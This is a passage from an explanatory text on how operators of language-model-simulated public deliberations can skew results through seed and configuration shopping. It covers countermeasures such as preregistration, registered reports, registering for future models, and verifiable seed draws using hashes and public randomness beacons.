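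Failures also leave room for choice. Suppose that 225 of 498 simulated citizens end in favour, 228 end against, and 45 give answers that the program can't read. Leaving out the 45 gives 49.7% support. Counting them as not in favour gives 45.2%. If someone reads the 45 answers and judges that 25 lean in favour, support is 50.2%. Each rule is defensible, but an operator who chooses between them after seeing the totals has chosen the result. Pawel and colleagues describe the same problem with statistical methods that sometimes fail to produce an estimate. A researcher can try several ways of handling the missing estimates until the favoured method looks best.

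Finally, the operator may report the percentage honestly but illustrate it with the most vivid transcript. Even if the citizens answered independently, a run with 83 rooms would contain on average one room that ended unanimously in favour and one or two that ended unanimously against. Many more rooms end unanimously when their members sway each other. Readers will probably remember an account of six citizens gradually persuading each other longer than the figure of 48%, and the operator could have found an equally good story for the other side in the same run.

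### Forking paths

People who have never deliberately selected results may feel that warnings about selection are meant for fraudsters. Gelman and Loken (2013) address that feeling among psychologists in *The garden of forking paths*, which is about significance tests. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data. This frequency is called the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

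The 5% is only correct if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. Running many tests and reporting the best, which Gelman and Loken call fishing, breaks this condition. They have no reason to think researchers regularly do that. More often, they believe, a researcher looks at the data, makes sensible decisions about whom to exclude and which groups to compare, and runs a single test. With different data, equally sensible decisions would have led to a different test. The researcher can truthfully deny fishing, but the p-value is still wrong, because chance had more than one way to produce a publishable finding.

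One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study reporting that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. The researchers' theory would also have fit an effect in the same direction for all women, or the reverse of the pattern they found. Gelman and Loken point out that these alternatives were available, without accusing the researchers of trying them.

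The same thing happens in a simulated deliberation when the operator sees the results before choosing whether to report support after the summaries or support after the discussion. If both measures have the mean and standard deviation of the running example and vary independently, the chance that a single run produces a majority to report is 52% instead of 31%. If the measures tend to move together, the chance is somewhat lower than 52%.

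Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair to criticise people for what they would have done with other data. In a study with human participants, nobody can know what that would have been, but someone running a simulation can rerun it with twenty other seeds and note which figure they would have reported as the main result each time. If the choice of measure changes with the seed, that choice was part of the selection.

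Researchers can also test a finding by repeating the study with a fixed plan. American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the magazine version of the essay, describes three psychologists who did this. They had found that political extremists literally saw shades of grey as closer to black or white than moderates did. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis exactly. Based on their first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

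Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that attention to misconduct makes matters worse, because critics end up implying that well-meaning scientists are cheats, and scientists who know they are not cheating conclude that their work is fine. Nagy and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern. They list 40 questionable practices, including optional stopping and choosing a favourable random seed, and deliberately leave intent out of the definition. They count a practice as questionable if it is likely to produce misleading conclusions, usually in the researcher's interest, whether from ambition, social pressure or ignorance.

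Estimates of how common such practices are among researchers vary with the wording of the question. Nagy and colleagues cite a survey of American psychologists that asked about ten practices. The share who admitted to using a practice at least once ranged from 1.7% to 66.5%, and was highest for the practices that seemed easiest to justify. They also cite a meta-analysis across many fields, which estimated that about one researcher in eight had engaged in at least one such practice. Nobody has comparable figures for operators of simulated publics.

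### Lucky seeds in research

Pawel and colleagues showed how selective design and reporting can make a method look better than it is in a simulation study. They invented a prediction method, AINET, that they expected to be no better than an established one called the elastic net. They first tested it according to a plan they had published in advance, and it performed almost identically to the elastic net. They then changed the process that generated the artificial data until AINET beat some competitors, dropped the elastic net from the comparison, and reported only the conditions with little data per variable. These steps made AINET look like an improvement, and they could give a respectable reason for each one.

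That was deliberate configuration shopping. They also list tuning the seed as a "particularly questionable practice" that is most effective when a study has few repetitions. They do not count how many researchers do it.

Machine learning provides better measurements of how much seed shopping can gain. There, the seed affects how training starts and the order of the training examples. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same image classifier with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points that could have passed for a publishable advance at the time. A bell curve with that standard deviation would give a gap of about 1.8 points over 10,000 draws. On ImageNet, a larger collection, Picard tried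 50 seeds for each of three models and found gaps of 0.4 to 0.5 points, again close to what a bell curve would give.

Picard suspected that researchers scan seeds inadvertently, and he accused no one of doing it deliberately. They adjust a model many times before publishing, and each adjustment also changes the random draws. If none of the adjustments has a real effect, researchers who keep the version with the best score are keeping the luckiest draw. An operator who polishes a prompt does the same. In the running example, trying ten wordings with no real effect on opinion still gives a 97% chance of at least one majority, which the operator will probably attribute to the wording.

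A lucky seed's advantage tends to disappear on new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images in half and scored every network on each half. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Their high scores on the first half reflected which images happened to be in it. Jordan found exceptions, including training that was unstable or too short, where some seeds did produce better networks.

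Choosing a seed can be legitimate in machine learning. Someone who needs a good classifier may train several and keep the best, and Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, counts this as a safe use of seeds. He considers it risky to rely on one fixed seed for the sake of replicability, or to vary only the seed when comparing the scores of different systems. More than half of the 85 language processing papers he examined did at least one of these. His count doesn't measure seed shopping, but it suggests that many researchers had given little thought to how a seed affects a result. The case for keeping the best classifier doesn't apply to simulations of public opinion, because a seed that yields 58% support is no better than one that yields 48%.

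### Choosing the model that gives the answer

The most extensive evidence on configuration shopping with language models comes from a related task, labelling texts. Social scientists use language models to sort tweets, news articles or party manifestos into categories, then test hypotheses on the labels, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 such tasks, most already labelled by human annotators. They had 18 models relabel the texts using five to seven plausible prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with each set of labels and checked whether the conclusion matched the one from the original labels.

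They first asked how often a researcher who picked a reasonable model and prompt at random would reach a wrong conclusion. The error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the original labels. Drawing conclusions at random would have given about 62%. The rate also varied by task, from about 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models at tasks such as classifying ideology. The temperature was zero throughout, so random word choice did not cause the errors.

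They then asked what a researcher could achieve by trying all the combinations and keeping the most convenient one. Where the original labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where the labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models lowered these rates, but a researcher could still invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

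All 18 models are now old. The strongest included GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters, and today's models probably label texts more accurately. Baumann and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors, though the gains diminished with size. Labelling also differs from playing a citizen, because a label can usually be judged right or wrong. The error rates therefore don't carry over to simulated deliberations, but researchers who run these simulations can still choose among models and prompts.

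Their figures also show that the formula for the best of $n$ runs does not hold across configurations. Each of the seven best models found a false difference about 27% of the time. If 35 combinations of model and prompt had erred independently at that rate, at least one would have done so in almost every case, but the actual share was 69.7%. The errors are not independent because some hypotheses are harder to get wrong than others and models tend to make the same mistakes. Runs that differ only in their seed are independent, so an operator who knows $p$ can calculate the exact odds of successful seed shopping. Finding out what an operator could have obtained from other configurations requires running them.

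## Preregistration and registered reports for simulated deliberations

An operator can settle most of these choices before any result exists. A preregistration is a dated public plan, filed before the runs, that fixes what the operator will run and how they will summarise the results. Readers can then compare the published figure with the plan. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials at ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000, and psychologists began preregistering studies about fifteen years later. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021) report that the registry AsPredicted received a few dozen plans a month in late 2015 and well over a thousand a month in 2020.

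Binney et al. rank forms of preregistration by how much they control bias. The weakest is uploading a plan to an online repository. Researchers can also publish the plan as a separate peer-reviewed paper or submit it as a registered report. In a registered report, before there are any results, reviewers approve the plan and a journal promises to publish the study.

### What the plan has to fix

Operators can start from existing templates. In *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 articles in which researchers tested statistical methods on artificial data. Only 8% justified the number of repetitions, 19% reported whether any repetition had failed to give a result, and 77% gave no measure of uncertainty. Siepe and colleagues responded with the *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies* (2024), a questionnaire for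 planning such studies. The Center for Open Science has since presented the template to users of its registry, OSF, in *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*.

Most of the questions also apply to a simulated deliberation, including those on repetitions, failures and earlier simulations by the same researchers. The questions about bias don't apply, because they are meant for studies in which the researchers generated the data and so know the true answer.

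Two further templates are specific to language models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) covers experiments in which models replace human participants. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts the short AsPredicted form. An operator of a simulated deliberation has to add the rooms, the speaking order and the number of rounds to either template.

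Vaccaro wants the plan to include every prompt in full, with its formatting. The plan should also give the model's exact version and the date of access, because a product name such as "GPT-4" is not enough to identify the model. For a model that the operator hosts, it should instead give a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If another language model scores the speeches, the plan should include that model's version and prompt too.

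For the number of runs, Siepe and colleagues recommend working backwards from the precision needed. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the mean of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is the typical distance between that mean and the average over all seeds. A target standard error of $e$ therefore requires

$$n = \left(\frac{s}{e}\right)^2$$

runs. In the running example $s$ is 4 points, so a standard error of half a point takes 64 runs. But if the figure of 4 comes from a pilot of 30 runs, the true standard deviation could be as high as 5.4, and then it takes 117.

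A preregistration should also include rules for failed runs. When an answer was unreadable, Thomas and colleagues tried once more with identical settings and dropped the answer if it failed again. They discarded a model if more than half its answers were unreadable. Deliberations also need a rule for runs that crash halfway. An operator who can see the running total could stop an unpromising run and call it a crash, so the program should not display any results until all runs have finished.

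The operator also has to state in advance what would count as support for the proposal. Otherwise they can describe an average of 48% as a defeat, a near tie or a surprisingly strong showing, depending on what they hoped for.

### A model plan

This plan is for the running example. To make it concrete, the proposal is to close a city centre to private cars.

| Item | What the operator commits to |
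|---|---|
| Question | "Do you support or oppose closing the city centre to private cars?" The order of the two answers is random for each citizen. |
| Model | One open-weight model on the operator's own machines, identified by version and file hash. Temperature 0 for surveys and 1 for speeches. |
| Personas | A file of 20,000 anonymous records from the city's last household survey. Each run draws 498, matched to the city by age, sex and district. |
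| Procedure | Survey, one-page summary from each side, second survey, three rounds of discussion in 83 rooms of six, final survey. The code and all prompts are attached. |
| Number of runs | 100, with no early stopping and no additions. |
| Seeds | The attached code computes all 100 from a public draw one week after the plan is lodged. |
| Failures | The operator restarts a crashed run with the same seed and logs the crash. Every completed run counts. An unreadable answer gets one repeat and then counts as no answer. |
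| Main outcome | Share choosing "support" in the final survey, among citizens who chose a side. |
| Summary | Mean of the 100 runs with a 95% interval, next to a chart of all 100 results. |
| Verdict | "Majority in favour" if the whole interval is above 50%, "majority against" if it is all below 50%, otherwise "no clear majority". |
| Other results | Support after the summaries and the number of unreadable answers, outside the headline. |
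| Earlier runs | A list of every run so far, with its purpose and result. |

With an average of 48% and a standard error of 0.4 points, the interval will run from about 47% to 49%, and the headline will be a majority against. Although 31% of single runs show a majority in favour, there is almost no chance of that headline under this plan, whichever 100 seeds are drawn. An operator who plans thousands of runs should also specify the smallest margin that matters, since with enough runs even an average of 49.9% would count as a majority against.

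The operator should deposit the plan somewhere that records the date independently, such as OSF, AsPredicted or Zenodo, because a dated copy that the operator keeps is weak evidence of when the plan was written. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies of a language model. The researchers froze one of their plans in a private repository and printed its hash, but they acknowledge that nobody independent recorded the time. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but not that the plan existed before the results.

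### Pilot runs and later changes

Writing a good plan requires trying the program first. Pilot runs reveal bugs and give the standard deviation needed to choose the number of runs, and all the templates allow them. They only have to be disclosed and kept separate from the 100 planned runs.

Vaccaro's template has fields for how many prompts and models the researchers tried, and for whether early results shaped the hypotheses. In her view, testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong. Readers still need to know about all fifteen, because the registered prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer.

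Operators can also run pilots that tell them little about the final result. They can debug the program on a different question, such as a new library instead of the car ban. The standard deviation may differ between the two questions, so they should allow for more runs than they calculate from the pilot. They can also adapt a technique that Pawel and colleagues recommend for comparing statistical methods, in which somebody shuffles the labels until the analysis is final. A colleague could recode the two answers as A and B, so that the person repairing the program doesn't know which one means support. This works only for the totals, because anyone who reads the transcripts can tell which answer is which.

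The operator can write remedies for foreseeable problems into the plan. In Vaccaro's example, from a test of ability, the researchers add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20% and switch to harder items from a reserve list if it is above 90%. In a deliberation, the rule might be to use a second, simpler survey prompt from the appendix if more than 5% of pilot answers are unreadable.

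Other changes go into a new dated version of the plan, which gives the reason for the change and states whether anyone had seen results by then. The old version stays public. Siepe and colleagues did something similar in a small study illustrating their template. They found that the registered number of repetitions would not give the precision they wanted, so they increased it and reported the change.

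A bug found after the counted runs have started is harder to handle, because operators look harder for bugs when results disappoint them. The safest course is to publish the results of both versions and use new seeds for the corrected one. Pawel and colleagues point out that if researchers enlarge a simulation without changing the seed, it first reproduces the runs they have already seen, so the results that prompted them to continue are still in the data.

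### How a registered report works

A preregistered study can still go unpublished if its results are unwelcome. The textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* describes this as a particular risk for studies whose predictions fail. Registered reports address it by having journals decide whether to publish before the results exist.

At stage 1, the researchers submit their question, their reasons for asking it, detailed methods, an analysis plan and any preliminary data, according to *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026). Reviewers can object to a leading question or a missing control while the design is still easy to change. If they are satisfied, the journal accepts the study in principle, and the researchers carry it out.

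At stage 2, the researchers submit the finished paper. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, which journals can adopt and adapt freely, reviewers check that the introduction and hypotheses match the approved version, that the researchers followed the registered procedures, that any extra analyses are justified, and that the conclusions follow from the data. Editors cannot reject the paper for being unimportant or unsurprising.

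Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, call registered reports particularly promising for simulations. They expect preregistration to help most with mature methods and least with new ones, whose inventors are still exploring. By the same reasoning, a laboratory exploring how simulated deliberations behave doesn't need a registered report, but a city council that plans to quote a simulated percentage in a public debate should have one.

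### A registered report for a public body

A council that commissions a simulation has no journal editor to hold it to a promise, but it can set up the same safeguards itself. For the car ban, it might proceed as follows.

1. The council publishes a draft plan. The campaigns for and against the ban each nominate a reviewer, and the council appoints a statistician whom both accept.
2. The reviewers go through the question, the two summaries, the persona file and the rule for the verdict. Each campaign writes or approves the summary of its own case.
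3. When all three have signed, the council lodges the plan publicly and promises to publish the full results by a fixed date, whatever they are. The contract obliges the operator to publish them if the council doesn't.
4. The public draw supplies the seeds, and the operator carries out the runs.
5. The same reviewers compare the report with the plan. They can have errors corrected and attach comments, but they cannot stop publication.

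Reviewers from opposing sides are useful because they look for different faults. The ban's opponents will notice if the persona file contains few commuters, and its supporters will notice if the summary against the ban is twice as long as the summary for it. Siepe and colleagues mention collaboration between opponents as one possible remedy for doubts about a simulation.

Signing a single plan beforehand also prevents opposing campaigns from registering rival simulations, and makes it harder for either to disown the result. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that researchers in crowded fields have an incentive to register designs that differ from what others have published. Where results depend on small details of design, this produces sound, preregistered studies that contradict each other. Two campaigns could do the same with a simulated public, each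 registering a defensible configuration that happens to favour it.

A journal reviewer can't know how a human study will turn out, but anyone with the prompts and a few dollars can run a simulated deliberation before its plan is approved. A campaign's reviewer might run the draft plan, see that it produces a majority against the ban, and then raise methodological objections in order to change the result. The council can limit this by having the reviewers settle the procedure on a practice question and by showing them only summary statistics of the persona file until they have signed. Where the two sides can't agree on a choice, the plan can include both versions, which turns it into a small multiverse analysis.

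### What registration has achieved

Nobody has yet measured whether registration makes simulated deliberations more trustworthy. The best evidence comes from medicine.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The other 25 were published in 2000 or later and had all been registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

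Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies also did not lose influence, as they contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. However, 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of the trials might have reported success, close to the share before 2000.

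This compares two periods, and other things changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Still, 12 trials had a positive result on an outcome other than their main one, which is roughly what one would expect if the freedom to choose outcomes had produced many of the earlier positive results.

Registration achieves much less if nobody compares the paper with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for every trial published over a few months in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed a standard that requires correct reporting of outcomes. They found 58 misreported trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across 67 trials, researchers left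 out 354 outcomes they had specified in advance and silently added 357 they had not, or more than five of each per trial. These counts include minor outcomes as well as main ones, so they don't mean that most of the headline findings were wrong. But the misreporting happened even though the researchers knew their plans were on record and the journals had strict rules. A council should therefore name someone to do the checking, as in step 5 above, rather than rely on readers.

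Vaccaro cites three reviews of research in psychology and related fields in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. One of them, by Scheel and colleagues (2021), compared registered reports with ordinary papers. Selection could explain part of the difference, since researchers may prefer to register studies whose outcome they are unsure of.

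Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) preregistered a silicon sample in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They used GPT-4.1 to play each of the 1,271 people who had answered a Baltimore survey in 2025, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. On July 8, 2026, before anyone had put those questions to people, they registered the simulated answers together with the exact model version, the tests and the pass marks. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

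The simulation passed four of the six registered tests. It ranked the questions well by their average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also predicted which questions would divide city from county residents (0.88), Black from White residents (0.68) and people in full-time work from the unemployed (0.57). It failed to predict which questions would draw the most varied answers (0.31) or divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). Its estimates for individual questions could be far off. For example, it estimated that 64% of residents had opened a window in the previous 24 hours, compared with 37.5% in the survey.

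Bafna and colleagues also tried two versions of the model with extra training on earlier survey answers. One passed five of the six tests and the other passed all six. The plan had named the version without this extra training as the main test, so the headline result remained four out of six. Without a plan, a less scrupulous team could have presented the version that passed all six as the one it had intended to use.

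Bafna and colleagues could hardly have cheated by running the simulation many times before registering, because they were predicting answers that people had not yet given and couldn't have known which run to keep. But the operator of a simulated deliberation usually registers the procedure rather than a prediction, and in many cases there will never be a human result to compare with the simulation.

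### Running first and registering afterwards

Preregistration protects a human study because the answers do not exist when the researchers register the plan. With a simulated public, an operator can privately try configurations until one produces the desired majority, then register a plan built around it and rerun it as the official study. Doing the same with people would require surveying a panel in secret. Pawel and colleagues concede that registration cannot prevent this in simulations, and Siepe and colleagues admit that the date of a simulation plan is hard to verify.

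Vaccaro argues that registration is needed because high costs no longer discourage researchers from searching for a good result. Some economists see little point in it. She quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

A formal model by economists supports her concern about cost. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) model researchers who preregister a study, discard a poor result and repeat the whole experiment. In their model, this always makes published estimates more biased than they would be from journals' preference for significant results alone. Each repetition is harder than the last, because researchers run out of sites, participants and reputation, and this limits the bias. A simulation has no such limit,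 because the hundredth private run costs the same as the first.

How much an operator gains from private runs depends on who controls the seeds. The table gives the results for the running example, assuming that the operator hosts the model, so a given seed always gives the same result, and that the averages of different configurations again have a standard deviation of 5 points.

| What the operator does in private | Registered result if the operator picks the seeds | Registered result if the seeds come from a later draw |
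|---|---|---|
| Tries seeds until one run shows a majority, then registers a single run | A majority, with certainty | A majority 31% of the time |
| Tries 1,000 seeds and registers the best 100 | Average of 55% | Average of 48% |
| Tries ten configurations once each and registers the best | 58% | 54% |

The second row shows that a large number of runs doesn't prevent fraud if the operator supplies the list of seeds. Picking the best 100 of 1,000 runs would give results suspiciously close together, but the operator could instead pick 100 that form an ordinary bell curve around 52%. A simple list such as 1 to 100 is harder to abuse. With only a few runs, though, the operator can keep that list and make trivial changes to a prompt until the runs give the desired result, since every change alters the random choice of words.

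Drawing seeds after the preregistration is lodged prevents researchers from choosing seeds for the results they give. If the seeds depend on an event that nobody could have predicted, such as a lottery draw, they also show that the counted runs took place after that event. The ADEMP template suggests this method for that reason.

The third row is less encouraging, because only about four of the ten points that the operator gained by trying ten configurations were luck and disappear with new seeds. The other six come from the configuration and will appear under any seed. With 100 runs, the registered study would then report an average of about 54%, with an interval of less than a point either way, and conclude that a majority was in favour, even though the operator did everything correctly after lodging the plan.

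An operator could also register ten different plans privately, run all of them with properly drawn seeds, and publish only the one with the best result, which would be about 56%. Registries make this harder. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and that OSF makes every plan public after a waiting period. There is no good reason to wait when a simulation is meant to inform the public, and the body commissioning it can require the plan to be public from the first day.

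Registration constrains even a determined operator by removing all the choices that come after the counted runs, including the choice of outcome, the treatment of unreadable answers and the wording of the verdict. If the plan must also list earlier runs, the operator can no longer hide private runs just by not mentioning them. They would have to sign a false statement, which a colleague, an invoice or a vendor's usage records could later expose. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest people can lie in a registration, but expects the record to make lying riskier. The list alone may be enough to stop an honest operator from drifting towards the expected answer.

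### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to restore the condition that makes registration work in studies of people. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model to be released. Because that model was not available before registration, the researcher cannot have tuned the prompt on it.

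Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predated public chatbots, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day should be lower about half the time. They applied 11 configurations to 20 models and counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or to judge the later day lower in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

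The manipulation usually failed on the next model, in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, registering on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later, and one of the seven configurations that had worked on the model before it worked on Grok 4.20. The procedure still blocked at least 60% of manipulations when they assumed a cunning researcher who registers the configuration with the best record so far. Real effects survived about as well as they did in a repeat with the same model.

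Their full results also show how much of the advantage from tuning carried over to the next model. For the diaries, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% line, and a configuration that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time. Earlier success therefore gave almost no advantage, which is what the procedure is meant to achieve. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so a tuned configuration kept part of its advantage. The thresholds were low enough that, with 100 pairs, many of the successes on the diaries were probably luck, which would not carry over to another model.

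Large, systematic effects probably carry over to a new model more often. The added prompt line in the Shin-Kori simulations reversed the majority in five of six models. An operator who had found that line on the first five models and registered it for the sixth would have had a good chance of getting the same majority. Registering for the next model therefore protects well against tricks that exploit a quirk of one model, but rather little against a prompt that pushes every model the same way, so the council also needs reviewers who read the prompt.

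The delay is short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10 days for the next eligible model. The greater inconvenience is that the operator has to accept a model that nobody has tested in the role of a citizen. Thomas and colleagues suggest registering minimum standards, such as a benchmark score or a maximum share of unreadable answers, and moving to the next release if a model falls short. The operator has to be able to check these standards without looking at the headline result, or could use them to choose that result. The procedure also assumes that the operator has no access to unreleased models, so a laboratory that builds its own models, or a partner that tests them before release, would have to register for a competitor's model.

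## Drawing seeds that the operator cannot choose, and logging every run

The model plan for the car ban takes its 100 seeds from a public draw held one week after the operator lodges the plan. The draw only helps if the operator can't predict it and can't alter the plan afterwards. The usual method is to fix everything the draw will act on before the random number exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published such a procedure in 2004 for picking committee members. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) applies the same idea to audits of secret datasets.

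### Freezing the files with a hash

The model plan identifies the model by its hash, and the operator can freeze all the other files in the same way. SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Adding one comma to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. By publishing those 64 characters, an operator commits to gigabytes of code, prompts, personas and model weights without showing them to anyone. When the operator later releases the files, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published hash.

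Hashing does not hide the contents of short or predictable files. A persona consisting of age, sex, province, occupation and party has few possible combinations, so an outsider could hash all of them and look for a match. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by adding 32 secret random bytes, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. An operator who publishes one hash per persona should do the same, but a salt is hardly necessary for a single hash of a file of 20,000 records.

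### Waiting for a public value

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. The American standards agency NIST runs one that, according to its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each post includes a number, a time stamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so even NIST can't change an old value unnoticed. NIST still labels the service a beta version, and users have to trust NIST not to look at values before publishing them.

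The drand beacon doesn't require trust in a single organisation, because the members of a consortium called the League of Entropy produce each value jointly. Nobody can predict a value unless a threshold number of members collude. According to *quicknet is live* (2023), drand's faster network publishes a value every three seconds. Dice thrown in front of an audience also work, and people who distrust cryptography may find them more convincing.

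The operator can still influence the seeds after committing to use a public random value if they decide later which value counts or how to turn it into seeds. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) says that audits in general need a precisely specified procedure as well as public randomness. The plan should also cover what to do if the beacon produces no value at the appointed time. CURBy, a newer beacon based on quantum physics, produced a value in 99.7% of attempts during its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report.

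### The procedure

1. The operator freezes the code, prompts, persona file, model version and rules for summarising the results.
2. The operator publishes the hash of these files, names one future public value, such as the first drand value after noon on a given day, and gives the formula that turns it into seeds. An independent service records the date.
3. Everyone waits for the value.
4. The operator computes the seed of every run from it.
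5. The operator executes all the planned runs and publishes every result.
6. The operator opens the frozen files, or shows them to an auditor if they contain private data. The checker hashes them, recomputes the seeds and compares both with what the operator published.

A suitable formula for the seed of run $i$ is

$$\text{seed}_i = \text{SHA-256}(h \,\|\, R \,\|\, i)$$

where $h$ is the hash of the frozen files, $R$ is the public value, and the bars mean that the program joins the three end to end. Karamuk and colleagues combine the hash with the beacon value in much the same way, following a method that NIST describes for audits. Including $h$ ties the seeds to one exact set of files. If the operator changes a prompt after the draw, $h$ changes, and so does every seed.

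### A small example

Suppose, in a simplified example with four-digit numbers, that the hash $h$ of the frozen files is 4271, the plan calls for three runs, and four ten-sided dice will supply $R$ on Friday. Instead of using SHA-256, this version calculates the seed for run $i$ as the remainder when $h + i \times R$ is divided by 9,973. The dice show 6180, so $R = 6180$.

| Run | Calculation | Seed | Support |
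|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,271 + 6,180 = 10,451 | 478 | 45% |
| 2 | 4,271 + 12,360 = 16,631 | 6658 | 52% |
| 3 | 4,271 + 18,540 = 22,811 | 2865 | 46% |

The operator has to report all three results, which average 47.7%. If the operator secretly rewords a prompt after the draw and the new files have the hash 8830, the first seed should be 5037, so the published run with seed 478 no longer matches the files.

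The same calculation gives no protection if the operator knows the dice roll before freezing the files. An operator who learns on Monday that $R$ is 6180 and freezes the files on Friday has all week to try different wordings. Even an extra comma gives three new seeds, and the operator can compute the hash, seeds and final average for each version. On Friday the operator publishes the version with the average they like best. Its hash, dice roll and seeds all agree, so only the dates could reveal what happened.

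How much this helps the operator depends on the number of planned runs. The figures below are for the running example, where support averages 48% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and assume that the wordings have no real effect on opinion.

| Planned runs | Chance that one wording gives an average above 50% | Chance that at least one of ten wordings does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 97% |
| 3 | 19% | 88% |
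| 10 | 6% | 44% |
| 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 350,000 |

With 100 runs there is almost no luck left to exploit, so the order of events matters most in small studies.

*TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of models that classify conflicts between Chinese laws, shows how easily researchers can overlook the need to fix the plan before the seeds can be known. The researchers registered their plan on 15 May 2026 with 18 main seeds and 12 reserves, all computed from the hash of an earlier preregistration of theirs. This stopped them from picking seeds after seeing the registered results. But the hash existed while they were drafting the new plan, so they could have worked out the seeds and adjusted the plan to them. Nothing suggests that they did, but computing the seeds from a beacon value published the day after registration would have made it impossible.

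### Where people already do this

Some American states roll dice in public as part of election audits. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine a random sample of paper ballots by hand to check that the machines counted correctly. Anyone who knew in advance which ballots officials would examine could tamper with the others.

Colorado has audited every statewide election this way since 2017. In 2025 the state chose the contests to audit on 7 November, the counties finished processing ballots on 14 November, and the Secretary of State drew the seed at a public meeting on 17 November (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025). The office then published all twenty digits, 54023377576816319259, and a link to the selection software's source code in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The state's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random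 Seed* (2022) describes staff rolling a ten-sided die once for each digit while the public watches a livestream.

Homan (2026), in *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, reports that twenty participants, including members of the audience, each rolled one die in May 2026 to make a twenty-digit number. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counts Georgia among five states that hold such an audit after each election.

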